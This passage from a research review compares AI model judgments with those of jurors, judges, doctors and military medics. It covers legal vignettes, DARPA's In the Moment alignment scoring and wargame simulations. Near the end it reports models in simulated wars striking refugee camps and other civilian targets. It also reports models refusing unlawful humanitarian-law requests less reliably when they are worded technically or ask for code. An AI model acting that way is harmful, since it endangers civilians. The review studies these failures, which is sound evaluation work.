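Patel and colleagues turned each group's typical answers to the 25 questions into a profile to find out which people the models most resembled. They rescaled the answers so that dollars and days counted equally, then compared the profiles using *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when two profiles have the same pattern. Every company's models were closer to men than to women, to white people than to everyone else, to people aged 45 or over than to younger people, and to people with a bachelor's degree than to those with less education.

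The differences were small. The largest was for education, with an average similarity of 0.706 for people with a degree and 0.687 for those without. A simulated comparison drawn at random from the group with degrees would show a closer match than one drawn from the group without about 57% of the time. For men and women, the figure would be about 53%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

These differences were statistically significant partly because the researchers compared thousands of simulated profiles, which they built from the answers of about 250 people. Only about 65 of those people were not white, and the researchers combined Asian, Black, Hispanic and mixed-race participants into one group.

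The human groups also rarely disagreed, differing significantly only on the questions about lawyers' fees, interest rates and permit prices. People with a degree gave higher figures for lawyers' fees, and every company's models gave answers closer to theirs. Kahan and colleagues found much larger differences by race when people judged a police chase, so short questions about quantities may miss the cases where it matters most which group a model resembles.

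### What a bare question can show

A person who is asked how long the government can detain an immigrant may picture someone waiting for a flight, or a convicted criminal fighting removal. The question gives no facts about the case, so people and models may answer differently because they imagine different cases, judge them differently, or both. Patel and colleagues left out such details to match earlier research and because people often ask chatbots short questions like these. The results are therefore more informative about casual questions to a chatbot than about jurors, who hear evidence before they decide.

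Because the models were not allowed to reason, the study measured their immediate answers. Some of them, such as DeepSeek-R1, normally reason at length before answering. The human participants also answered quickly, taking less than seven minutes on average for the whole survey, or at most 16 seconds per question.

Every question also had only one wording. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models interpret the ordinary meaning of legal words, found that slight changes to a question's format could lead to very different conclusions. A median of 90 days might therefore change if the question asked for an answer in months.

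Patel and colleagues removed extreme answers from both groups. They argue that this makes their finding of uniformity more cautious, because it narrows the range of human answers. That is true where people vary more than models, but on detention, where the models varied more, it could exaggerate the difference. It removed about a tenth of the human answers on detention. Some were probably careless, but a person who answers "180 days" may sincerely believe it, and a study of disagreement should keep that answer unless there is a reason to doubt it.

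All 26 models date from 2024 or 2025, so the exact medians may not hold for current ones.

### Changing one fact at a time

A researcher can change one fact in a story and see whether people and models change their judgments in the same direction, instead of asking for a number. Arbel (2025) did this in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, repeating published experiments on up to eight models, including GPT-5 Chat, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and collecting about 10,000 simulated judgments.

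Arbel calls the method a *silicon randomized controlled trial*. The models make each judgment in a new session. Arbel ran every experiment once with the models playing invented people, such as a 61-year-old homeowner who leans Democrat, and once without these personas.

The negligence experiment repeated Jaeger's 2021 study, in which people judged someone who had skipped a precaution before an accident. The stories varied the share of people who usually took the precaution (10% or 90%) and whether it was cheap enough to be worth taking. The consent experiment repeated a study by the legal scholar Roseanna Sommers about a customer who buys something mainly to earn reward points and plans to give the item away. The clerk lies about what the item is in one version and about whether the purchase earns points in the other.

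| Change to the story | Effect on people | Effect on models |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of people take the precaution, instead of 10% (negligence, 21-point scale) | +4.98 | +9.71 |
| The precaution was worth its cost (negligence, 21-point scale) | +1.11 | +4.41 |
| The lie is about the points, not the item (how much it mattered, 1 to 7) | +0.85 | +1.40 |
| The lie is about the points, not the item (how far the customer consented, 1 to 7) | +1.04 | +0.35 |

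Every effect has the same direction in both groups. The consent result is the most striking because it seems contradictory. People thought the lie about the points mattered more to the customer, yet also thought the customer had consented more. Seven of the eight models reproduced the effect on consent. A model that merely repeated legal doctrine probably would not have, since under that doctrine a lie that matters more is a stronger reason to reject consent.

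In the negligence experiment, common practice influenced every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro more than cost did. The models were much more sensitive to cost than people, whose small response could have been due to chance. Arbel suggests that the models may have learned from legal texts that cost should matter, or that Jaeger's study was too small to detect a real human effect. Arbel proposes repeating the human study with more participants, which would help show which explanation is right.

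Playing an invented person reduced the effect of cost from 6.75 to 4.41, which is closer to the figure for people, but increased the effect of common practice from 8.50 to 9.71, which is further from it.

The contract experiment offers weaker evidence. A consumer is told that there is no fee, then discovers that the fine print allows a charge of $2.99 for each payment. All eight models gave their highest rating to the likelihood that a court would enforce the fee, a lower rating to the consumer's consent and their lowest to the fairness of the fee. Ordinary people and respondents from Harvard and Yale law schools both gave the same order, so it doesn't show which group the models resemble. Overall, five of the eight models were closer to ordinary people than to the law school respondents, which could easily happen by chance (p = 0.36).

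The models may also have been trained on the original studies. Separate sessions prevent a model from comparing two versions of a story, but not from drawing on a published result. Arbel acknowledges that this kind of leakage remains possible. A tester can reduce the risk by writing new stories and giving them to both the models and a new group of people.

### Direction, level and spread

The two studies appear to disagree about how closely models resemble people because they measured different things. Suppose people say on average that a landlord should give 48 hours' notice for a routine inspection and 12 for a leaking pipe, and their answers for the inspection range from 6 hours to a week. Suppose also that a model always answers 24 hours for the inspection and 6 for the leak. The model's answers match the direction of the effect, since they also allow less notice for the leak. They don't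 match the level, because they are half as long as people's average answers, or the spread, because they never vary.

Arbel mainly tested which direction answers moved when the facts changed. Patel and colleagues compared the level and spread of answers to separate questions, without changing any facts. Models can therefore do well in Arbel's experiments and still give answers that few people would give.

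In Arbel's study, people and models both rated the customer's consent higher when the lie was about the points than when it was about the item. People's average rating was 4.72 for the lie about the points and 3.68 for the lie about the item, while the models' averages were 2.42 and 2.08. If a tester counted any rating above 4 as consent, the average person would find that the customer who was falsely promised points had consented to the purchase, and the average model would not.

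Arbel finds that models are better at showing what tends to matter to people than how much it matters, and sees the most direct use for them in legal questions that depend on what ordinary people think.

Matching the direction of an effect is a fairly undemanding test. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) discuss an attempt to repeat 156 published experiments with models. Depending on the model, the models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also found significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where the human studies had found none. If 50 facts influence people and 50 do not, a model at the top of both ranges would report an effect for about 40 of each. Some of the human studies may have been too small to find a real effect, but a tester with only the model's answers could not tell which ones.

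Models can also miss a difference that people find obvious. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that people consider it much less moral to campaign for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners than of wrongfully convicted ones, but the models largely rated the two as equally moral. The study used older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, and newer ones may do better. The result is still a good reason to test models on pairs of cases with similar wording but very different moral content.

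The same information can push newer models' judgments in opposite directions. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had 20 models play jurors in 500 invented criminal cases, with and without a statement from the defendant. On average, the statement made five models more lenient and 15 harsher. No people judged the same cases, so the study cannot show which models were closer to real jurors. It does show that we can learn little about one model by testing another, and that an average across models can hide opposite effects.

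Hullman and colleagues recommend collecting some human answers and using them to correct the models' answers. For example, if a model's consent ratings average two points lower than people's on cases both have judged, the tester can add two points to the model's average on similar cases. This works only if the shared cases are representative of the rest, and it may only modestly reduce the number of human answers needed when people's answers vary widely.

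### Higher guilt estimates, fewer guilty verdicts

A model can also match people on one question about a case and differ on another. In *LLMs as Jurors*, Sun, Zappalà and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the materials from an earlier experiment with human mock jurors. Before each response, the model received an eight-page transcript of a sexual assault trial. The transcript had 24 versions, which varied the defendant's race and social status, the number of accusers, and the delay before the accuser reported the assault.

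The models put the probability of guilt at about 64% on average, compared with 59% for people. Yet the models returned guilty verdicts in only 21% of responses, compared with 49% for people. Sun and colleagues suggest that the models required stronger proof, and some models explained that a "not guilty" verdict did not mean the defendant was innocent.

A rough calculation supports this. If guilt estimates follow a bell curve and every juror convicts when their estimate exceeds a fixed cutoff, the cutoff would be about 60% for people and 74% for the models. The calculation does not show whether the models are too cautious or people too ready to convict, since the law requires proof beyond reasonable doubt but does not give a percentage.

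The models had to answer nine extra questions, such as how credible the accuser seemed, before reaching a verdict, and this might have influenced them. But in a pilot study without those questions, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed the same pattern, with an average guilt estimate of 63% and guilty verdicts in 26% of responses. A tester should ask for both an estimate and a verdict, because a model can be harsher than people on one and more lenient on the other.

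This study also gives clearer evidence of uniformity than the pooled results on quantities, because it measured each model separately. The standard deviation of the guilt estimates ranged from 2.7 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 11.8 for o1. For people it ranged from 22 to 32, depending on the version of the trial.

Both the models and the people were harsher on white defendants and on defendants with several accusers. The delay in reporting made little difference to people, but the models were more likely to convict after a five-year delay than after a 35-year one. The reason seems to be that memories fade, since the models also rated the accuser's memory as stronger after the shorter delay.

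Closer agreement with people is not always an improvement. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) used six simplified criminal cases from Poland to test whether the order of the evidence affects judgments of guilt. In the original experiment, people rated guilt higher when the incriminating evidence came last. The order also affected GPT-4o's ratings, but it had less effect on those of the newer GPT-5.2. Telling the models to deliberate carefully or to act as legal experts did not reliably remove the effect. Scoring these models only on how closely they matched people could therefore penalize GPT-5.2 for being less biased.

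## Professional judgment: AI models compared with judges and doctors

Testers should compare a model with ordinary people on questions a jury would decide, and with professionals on questions a judge or doctor would decide. Professionals are expensive to recruit. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago Law School avoided that cost by giving AI models two cases that US federal judges had decided in earlier experiments.

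### A war-crimes appeal

Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn published the first of those experiments in 2016 as *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*. They gave 31 federal judges 55 minutes to decide a slightly altered version of a real appeal from an international war-crimes tribunal. The briefs focused on one easily understood legal issue. They varied whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent (an earlier ruling on the issue) and whether the defendant seemed sympathetic, which had no legal bearing on the appeal.

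Precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, while sympathy had a strong one. Law professors had predicted in a survey that precedent would matter more. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) compared these judges with 91 students from elite US law schools who had decided the same appeal. The students followed precedent and not sympathy. They also went through the documents differently and wrote different reasons.

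Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the appeal to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Like the students, it followed precedent and ignored sympathy. Changing the instructions made little difference. Posner and Saran asked the model to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and told it outright to consider sympathy, according to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a blog post that Claude drafted and they edited. GPT-4o sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but then dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

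The contrast between the model and the judges is less certain on precedent than on sympathy. With about 15 judges in each group, the 95% margin of error on a difference in their decisions is around 35 percentage points, so precedent could have influenced them a fair amount without the experiment detecting it. Spamann and Klöhn also describe the precedent as weak. An experienced judge might have had good legal reasons to give it little weight, in which case following the precedent would not show that the model reasoned better about the law.

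The result for students suggests that a model that matches a student panel may be quite unlike the judges whose work it would do. This matters when choosing a panel because law students are much easier to recruit than judges. Half of the Israeli experts who assessed the plans to kill suspected terrorists, for example, were master's students.

### Kansas or Nebraska

The second experiment concerned choice of law, the question of which state's law governs a dispute that involves more than one state. Klerman and Spamann (2024), in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges an invented car accident case. The accident happened in either Kansas or Nebraska, and both parties lived in the other state. The researchers told some of the judges that they sat in Wyoming, which uses a *rule* that the law of the place of the accident applies. They told the others that they sat in South Dakota,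 which uses a *discretionary standard* that the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute applies. The researchers also varied which party was more sympathetic.

In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran gave the problem to GPT-5, which reached the answer scored as correct in 100% of cases, compared with 52% for the judges. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also made no errors, though some other models did.

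To score answers to this problem, the researchers needed a correct answer for each state. In Wyoming this is simple, because the rule selects the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota's standard requires a judgment about which relationship matters most, and the scoring treats the law of the parties' shared home state as correct. Posner and Saran kept the earlier experiment's definition of an error as a departure from the law. They acknowledge that when the law is a standard, a judge who departs from its obvious reading may be using the discretion it gives.

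The judges' 52% seems to come more from applying the law of the accident site than from guessing. In a summary that Lutzi (2023) posted on the blog Conflict of Laws, Klerman and Spamann report that judges who were supposed to use the standard tended to decide according to the older place-of-accident rule. Judges who all applied that rule, wherever they sat, would score about 50%, because they would all be right in Wyoming and all wrong in South Dakota. Tossing a coin between the two states would also score 50% on average.

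The percentages are consistent with this. Klerman and Spamann found that about 77% of judges followed the law under the rule and fewer than half did under the standard. If the two groups were equal in size, an overall score of 52% implies about 27% under the standard, so roughly three-quarters of the judges in each group chose the law of the accident site. This estimate is uncertain because the two papers may count answers slightly differently. Posner and Saran write that the judges' compliance did not differ significantly between the rule and the standard, but a gap of 50 points among 61 people would be significant.

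### Error or discretion

The 52% may reflect mistakes by judges. Judges in Wyoming had no discretion, yet nearly a quarter of them did not apply the rule. Klerman and Spamann noted in a 2021 draft that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap on damages. They also found some bias towards plaintiffs under both the rule and the standard. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports Posner's remark in an April 2026 lecture that the judges occasionally got facts or law wrong.

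The other reading is that judges were using discretion as the law intends. This is plausible for South Dakota, whose "most significant relationship" test comes from the Restatement (Second) of Conflict of Laws, an influential summary of American law. In injury cases, the Restatement starts from the law of the place of injury and departs from it only if another state has a more significant relationship. A judge who applied the law of the place of the accident could therefore have been within the *permissible range*. This reading is much less plausible for Wyoming, unless one thinks judges may set aside a clear rule when they dislike its result.

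Even in South Dakota, these judges do not seem to have used much discretion. They seem to have fallen back on one familiar rule instead of responding to the particular case, which habit would explain as well as judgment would. A tester could learn more by asking a second group of judges whether a competent colleague could have chosen either state's law. If most said yes, both answers should be accepted in South Dakota, and only the Wyoming half of the test would have a single correct answer. GPT-5 would then lead the judges 100% to about 77%.

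GPT-5's perfect score means that it agreed every time with the researchers' reading of the standard. Those answers were acceptable, even if the opposite ones were too. But law schools teach this problem, and Klerman and Spamann had published their study, so GPT-5 may have learned the expected answers in training. A model that is consistent on a textbook question also may not be as consistent on a close one. The older models that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tested often contradicted themselves on appeals that had divided real judges.

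### Whose side the researchers take

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran accept that GPT-4o followed the law more accurately than the judges did, but ask whether this made it a better judge or a worse one. They conclude that the answer may depend less on progress in AI than on old disputes in legal philosophy. They lean toward the judges. They call the judges' apparent weakness "actually a strength", because human judges can depart from a rule when following it would lead to a bad outcome.

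They also argue that because GPT-4o decided much as students did, it must be a worse judge than the professionals, unless students are better judges than professionals are. Norton (2025), a US bankruptcy judge who discussed the study, found this very funny. Posner asked the audience, "Would you want law students to be judges?" when he made the point again in the 2026 lecture.

Judges are presumably better than students at judging overall, but the argument is incomplete because some of the differences between them may not be improvements. Experience might teach a judge to manage a trial and spot a weak argument while also making the judge more likely to favor a likeable defendant. If two people committed the same acts and only the more likeable one won on appeal, the court would have failed to treat like cases alike. GPT-4o did better than the judges in this respect.

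Judges may not respond to sympathy in every kind of case. In the car accident case, with about twice as many judges, Klerman and Spamann found no evidence that sympathy affected the result. The two cases differ in many ways, including the stakes and the area of law, so one result does not refute the other. But the claim that judges respond to sympathy and models do not is based on a single appeal.

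To support Posner and Saran's claim, an experiment would have to use cases in which following the rule is unjust. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) did this on a larger scale, with six experiments and about 50,000 decisions in total. It compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, on vignettes in which a legal rule conflicted with justice in the particular case. People balanced the two, but models told to follow the law largely ignored justice, and models told to decide by justice disregarded the rules.

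Katz and Zamir were slightly more successful than Posner and Saran at changing this behaviour. Asking the models to consider sympathy for the parties, or to predict what judges would decide, made them somewhat less formalist, though still far more rigid than people. Giving them precedents or requiring reasons had little effect. Because the models' decisions depend so much on whether the instructions mention law or justice, a tester should use the instructions the model will have in real use.

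The models' decisions also varied much less than people's. Such consistency is mostly a virtue in a judge, but if one rigid model replaces many judges, every party gets the same rigid treatment.

Posner's lecture raised other doubts about AI judges that do not depend on how they score. A model's written reasons may not be what produced its decision. Judges also work within a complex institution, where they respond to higher courts and to political and social pressure. And models learn law from published opinions, which give the official justification for a decision but may leave out the judge's real reasons. In a case that could go either way, Posner said, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

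### An AI arbitrator

Posner expects that AI could come into use in private arbitration, where the parties agree to let someone other than a court decide their dispute, before it does in courts. The American Arbitration Association, which administers arbitrations, has developed an AI system for them. Its head, Bridget McCormack, was chief justice of Michigan's Supreme Court and used to review complaints that lower courts had overlooked key evidence. Feiner (2026), in *All rise for JudgeGPT*, writes that the system would make mistakes, as judges do, but would have enough time for all its cases.

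AI arbitration systems are sold mainly on speed and low cost, which are easy to measure but don't show whether the decisions are sound. To test that, several human arbitrators and a system would have to decide the same case files independently. The result would be more convincing if it came from researchers with no stake in the product. Good evidence matters more in arbitration than in a trial court, since American courts rarely overturn an award just because the arbitrator misjudged the merits.

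### How doctors and models use new information

In a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*, McCoy and colleagues gave AI models script concordance tests. In these tests, the test-taker judges how a new finding affects a diagnosis or plan, and an answer earns more credit the more experts chose it. According to the preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, they assembled 750 questions from ten sets of tests in different countries and specialties. Nine of the sets were previously unreleased, so the models were less likely to have seen the answers in training.

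The human scores came from 1,070 medical students, 193 residents (qualified doctors in specialist training) and 300 attending physicians, who have finished it. McCoy and colleagues tested ten models. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* gives the scores of five:

| Model | Score | Trained to reason at length before answering |
|---|---|---|
| **o3** | 67.8% | Yes |
| **GPT-4o** | 63.9% | No |
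| **o1-preview** | 58.2% | Yes |
| **DeepSeek R1** | 55.5% | Yes |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview** | 52.1% | Yes |

The better models matched or beat the students on several of the tests, but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians. All of them did much worse on these tests than they usually do on multiple-choice medical exams.

McCoy and colleagues attribute much of the shortfall to overconfidence. The models too often said that a new finding greatly changed the assessment, and failed to recognise findings that should have changed nothing. Models trained to reason at length were especially prone to strong answers. PcMED Project suggests that this training might make a model less flexible under uncertainty. The scores are inconclusive on this point, because o3 had this training and scored highest.

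Some of the shortfall may also come from how the models use the scale. Suppose 15 specialists rate a finding from −2 to +2. One answers −1, four answer 0, eight answer +1 and two answer +2. A model that answers +2 earns 2/8 = 0.25, because two specialists chose that answer and eight chose the most popular one. A model that answers 0 earns 4/8 = 0.5, even though ten of the 15 specialists agree with the first model that the finding strengthens the diagnosis. If the tester merges the scale into "weaker", "no change" and "stronger", the first model earns full credit and the second earns 0.4. Reporting both scores would help separate models that misread the evidence from models that only exaggerate it. Concordance scoring also favours the middle of the scale, so a cautious model's higher score would not prove that it reasons better.

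These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well score higher. *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* (Narang, 2026) discusses a 2026 study in *Science* that found o1-preview outperformed physicians on several clinical reasoning tasks, including 76 emergency cases. The same model had scored only 58.2% on the concordance tests. Both results could be right if a model can be good at identifying a disease but poor at judging how much a new fact should change a doctor's mind.

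Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* describes a similar divide in an April 2026 study of 21 models, including GPT-5. The models were getting better at diagnosis when they had comprehensive information, but they still did poorly at listing possible diagnoses when information was lacking.

Treatment choices are a closer match for open legal standards, because specialists who see the same test results can prefer different treatments. A panel of breast cancer specialists votes on such questions at the St. Gallen conference. In *St. Gallen International Breast Cancer Consensus-Based Clinical Decision Validation*, published in February 2026, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.0 Pro and ChatGPT-4o agreed with the panel on 60% to 64% of questions. *Performance of large language models in ambiguous treatment scenarios*, from September 2026, compared models with the conference's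 2025 panel and found 54% to 64% agreement on the model's first choice. Agreement was 77% to 89% when the researchers also counted the model's second choice and left out questions with only two options.

The higher range is less impressive than it looks, because picking two of the three options at random would include the panel's answer 67% of the time. The lower range may not be poor, because if the winning option took 60% of the specialists' votes on average, a typical specialist would also have agreed with the panel's answer 60% of the time.

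### Panels, feedback and agreement

The legal experiments used a lot of professional time on very few questions. The 61 judges spent up to 50 minutes each on the car accident, or at most about 51 hours in total, and their work provided evidence about only one dispute. The concordance tests cover 750 questions, with an average of 30 attending physicians for each of the ten sets. McCoy and colleagues can therefore draw some conclusions about a model's general habits, such as a tendency to give extreme answers, while Posner and Saran cannot tell whether their judges would have behaved the same way in another appeal.

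Researchers could instead give each judge ten five-minute vignettes. But Holste and Spamann (2023), in *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making*, argue that only fairly realistic experiments, with real judges in particular, are likely to reflect what happens in court. They also point out that the few experiments that directly measure how much the law affects judges' decisions find a "puzzlingly weak" effect, and that large parts of the decisions remain unexplained. This makes it hard to set a target for an AI model.

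Doctors also get better feedback than judges. A biopsy or the course of an illness often shows whether a diagnosis was right, so a tester can sometimes check the panel of doctors as well as the model. A judge may learn that an appeal court disagreed, but that is another opinion. The advantage is smaller for treatment decisions, because nobody sees how the patient would have done on a different treatment.

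Doctors still disagree with one another, even with better feedback. For *ER-Reason* (2025), a set of tests built from real emergency-room notes, two attending physicians independently rated each step of a diagnosis. The paper describes their agreement as consistent with a comparable evaluation in which two doctors gave exactly the same rating 54% of the time. If 77% of the Wyoming judges applied the same state's law, two of them picked at random would match about 65% of the time. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the judges chose between only two states and would match at least half the time by chance. Chance agreement is usually much lower on a scale with several points, so 54% may reflect more real agreement than 65% does.

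*ER-Reason* used a third physician to settle disagreements and treated the result as ground truth. A model that sides with the overruled physician therefore gets no credit for that view, even though concordance scoring was meant to give it some.

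## Proportionality in war: what has been tested and what has not

Researchers have given AI models the same cases as jurors, judges and doctors, but no published study appears to have had AI models and officers or military lawyers judge the proportionality of the same set of strikes. The closest studies cover battlefield medicine, simulated wars in which models pick targets, and requests that are openly unlawful. They have produced useful methods and some worrying results, but they barely address when civilian harm is excessive.

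### DARPA's In the Moment program

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, announced a program called In the Moment in March 2022. Its call for proposals, *In the Moment* (2022), concerns decisions that have no right answer and on which trusted people often disagree. The program started with triage, deciding which casualties to treat first. Its long-term aim was an algorithm that could make such decisions without a human supervising each one.

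The idea came from medical imaging, according to DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022). Radiologists may disagree about where an organ ends, so researchers check whether an algorithm's outline falls within the spread of experts' outlines. In the Moment applies the same approach to people's decision-making tendencies.

The researchers first measure these tendencies, which they call *attributes*. For example, "merit focus" is how much a medic considers whether patients are to blame for what happened, and "affiliation focus" is how much the medic favours patients from their own unit. The researchers measure an attribute by asking people to choose between patients in short scenarios. In one, which appears in *ALIGN* (2025), a thief has worse injuries than the person who tried to stop the theft. A medic with a strong merit focus might treat the thief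 second.

Other teams then build algorithms that match a chosen person. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes one contractor's method. A language model rates how strongly each option reflects an attribute, and a formula picks the option whose rating is closest to the person's own score. Suppose a medic's merit focus is 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the model rates treating the thief first at 0.1 and treating the other patient first at 0.9, the distances are 0.7 and 0.1, so the algorithm treats the other patient first.

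The next step is to calculate an *alignment score*, which shows how closely the algorithm's tendencies match the person's. Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, first tried describing each person with a single number. Even algorithms that they had designed to match perfectly then scored only about 0.3 to 0.5 out of 1. They switched to describing each person with a distribution, which also captures how much the person's choices vary, and compared distributions using the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*:

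divergence = H(M) − [H(P) + H(Q)] / 2

P is the person's distribution, Q is the algorithm's and M is the average of the two. H is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. With logarithms to base 2, the divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. In a simplified example with two options, suppose a medic chooses to save the most lives in 80% of scenarios. The divergence is about 0.03 if the algorithm does so in 60% of them and about 0.28 if it does so in 20%.

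Finally, the researchers show people the decisions of several humans and algorithms without revealing which is which. They ask people how much they trust each decision-maker and which they would let decide for them. DARPA's original plan included an experienced human as a control, and a baseline algorithm that knew nothing about the target person's attributes.

### Does alignment lead to trust?

In an initial trial with 32 participants, including military medics, emergency doctors, nurses and paramedics, Cohn and colleagues found no significant link between alignment and trust. They then shortened the scenarios, added a standard estimate of how badly each patient was hurt, and showed participants the options each decision-maker had turned down.

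In the next study, people were more willing to trust and delegate to decision-makers who resembled them in how they valued saving the most lives. The results for a second attribute, concern for patients' later quality of life, were weak or inconsistent. A link appeared for both attributes only after the researchers changed how they measured them and recalculated the scores. The new method may well be better, but they developed it after seeing the disappointing result, so it needs a test on new participants.

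In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, the program's evaluation team (McVay, de Visser and colleagues) found a clearer link between alignment and trust among 64 military medical staff. Most were probably combat medics, who made up 52 of the 75 people recruited. Participants trusted a decision-maker more if its choices were closer to their own, with a correlation of 0.22 for single attributes and 0.23 for combinations. When they had to choose between an aligned algorithm and the baseline, they picked the aligned one 85% of the time.

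A correlation of 0.22 means that alignment explains only about 5% of the variation in trust. This is consistent with the high rate of preference for the aligned algorithm, because someone who trusts one algorithm only slightly more than another will still pick it when forced to choose. DARPA's 2022 targets for the second phase were an 85% preference for the aligned algorithm and a correlation of 0.5 between alignment and trust. The evaluators' results met the first target but fell well below the second, although DARPA specified a slightly different type of correlation.

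McVay and colleagues also found that the attributes predicted what people did in a virtual-reality triage exercise, such as the order in which they treated patients. The short scenarios therefore seem to measure something that affects behaviour in more realistic conditions. People from companies that built the program's algorithms and measurements co-wrote the paper, so a replication by outsiders would be useful.

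The second phase began in April 2025. DARPA had planned to move on to disasters with mass casualties, but Kitware describes a move into cybersecurity, where a defender may have to choose between keeping a system running and keeping its data secret. The teams are also trying to match several attributes at once, even when they conflict. According to its current program page, *In the Moment*, DARPA also aims to develop a theory that predicts decisions and delegation across different fields.

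### Matching a person or meeting a legal standard

An algorithm with a high alignment score decides as a particular person would, but that person may decide badly or even unlawfully. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025), which tests Kitware's method, defines the correct choice as the option closest to the target profile. If the target is a medic who always treats the less blameworthy patient first, the algorithm is scored as correct when it does the same.

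Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order in which medics treat wounded soldiers. A medic with a very strong affiliation focus might treat a lightly wounded comrade before a dying enemy soldier. An algorithm that copied this choice would break the law but still earn a high alignment score, and the medic would probably trust it.

The same problem would arise with strikes. Suppose one officer would accept 10 civilian deaths to destroy a radar and another would accept 80. Two algorithms could match these officers perfectly, and each officer might happily delegate to the matching algorithm. Neither the match nor the willingness to delegate would show whether 80 deaths is within the permissible range.

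There is still a good reason to match an algorithm to an individual. In one of DARPA's examples, the head of a field hospital uses an algorithm for triage and would probably be held responsible for its decisions. If the law permits several choices, that person can reasonably want the algorithm to choose as they would. A tester should therefore check first that the algorithm rejects unlawful options, and only then measure how well it matches the person on the rest. DARPA gave legal and ethical questions to a separate team, whose tasks included drafting a model for certifying triage algorithms.

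DARPA also expected the evaluators to supply a reference group of perhaps three to five trusted people. That may be enough to test whether an algorithm can copy someone, but is far too few to establish what competent people in general would accept.

### Ninety simulated wars

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, studied targeting decisions directly. In each simulation, one AI model played all six invented nations in a crisis lasting 14 turns. Each nation could take up to three actions per turn from a list of 30, ranging from sending messages to bombing a hospital. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of three models, divided equally among crises in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

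The study counted strikes on civilian targets, such as refugee camps, and on *dual-use* targets, which serve both civilians and armed forces, such as bridges and power stations:

| Model | Simulations with a strike on a civilian target | Civilian targets struck per simulation | Dual-use targets struck per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **LLaMA 3.1** | 20 of 30 | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| **GPT-4o** | About 10 of 30 | 1.50 | 16.83 |
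| **Gemini 2.5** | 5 of 30 | 0.90 | 14.77 |

Gemini's average of 0.90 strikes on civilian targets per simulation comes from 27 strikes, all in five simulations, or about five in each. LLaMA also averaged about five in the simulations where it struck any civilian targets. The models therefore differed mainly in how many simulations included such strikes, and much less in the number of strikes within those simulations. One possible reason is that the nations retaliated against each other, since a single model played all six.

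The count of civilian targets measures compliance with something close to a *rule*. Armed forces may not deliberately attack a hospital or a refugee camp, however great the military advantage, so no one has to weigh that advantage against the harm. There are exceptions, such as when the enemy launches attacks from a hospital, but a tester can still write an answer key by stating that nothing like this is happening. Drinkall's list is less clear about commercial airports, which it classes as civilian even though an air force might be using the runway.

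The count of dual-use targets is only the number of cases that need a proportionality judgment. A bridge that carries enemy tanks can be a lawful target, but whether an attack on it is proportionate depends on who is crossing and how much the attack would delay the tanks. If a model struck 17 such targets, anywhere from none to all of the strikes may have been lawful. Drinkall calls these strikes a grey zone and does not treat them as violations.

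Drinkall also estimated the civilian deaths from each type of strike, using the average of three historical attacks. The estimates range from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city. Across all three models, the average estimate for the strikes they chose rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. This is a good reason to test models over a series of decisions, because separate vignettes would not show whether a model becomes more tolerant of harm as a war goes on.

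The estimates cannot show whether that harm was excessive, since they do not account for the military advantage. They also leave out the time of day and whether the attacker gave a warning. They include no deaths from strikes on military targets, so an attack on a command post beneath occupied apartments, a typical proportionality problem, would add nothing to a model's score.

Averaging the estimates per strike can also mislead. A model that attacks one railway station, with 30 expected deaths, has an average of 30. If it also attacks ten bridges, the expected deaths rise to 80 but the average falls to about 7. A tester should report the total as well.

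Drinkall acknowledges that the results may depend heavily on the scenario and the list of actions, half of which were strikes. The models are old, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current ones. The study had no human players, and Drinkall suggests that future work compare models' targeting decisions with people's.

### Unlawful requests and a wargame

Another way to test a model is to ask it to help break the law. Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025), in *From Rogue to Safe AI*, gave eight models 322 requests that involved violating international humanitarian law, based on 161 customary rules that the ICRC has identified. Most models refused these requests, but less reliably when the requests used technical language or asked for computer code. Adding a standard safety instruction made most models explain their refusals better.

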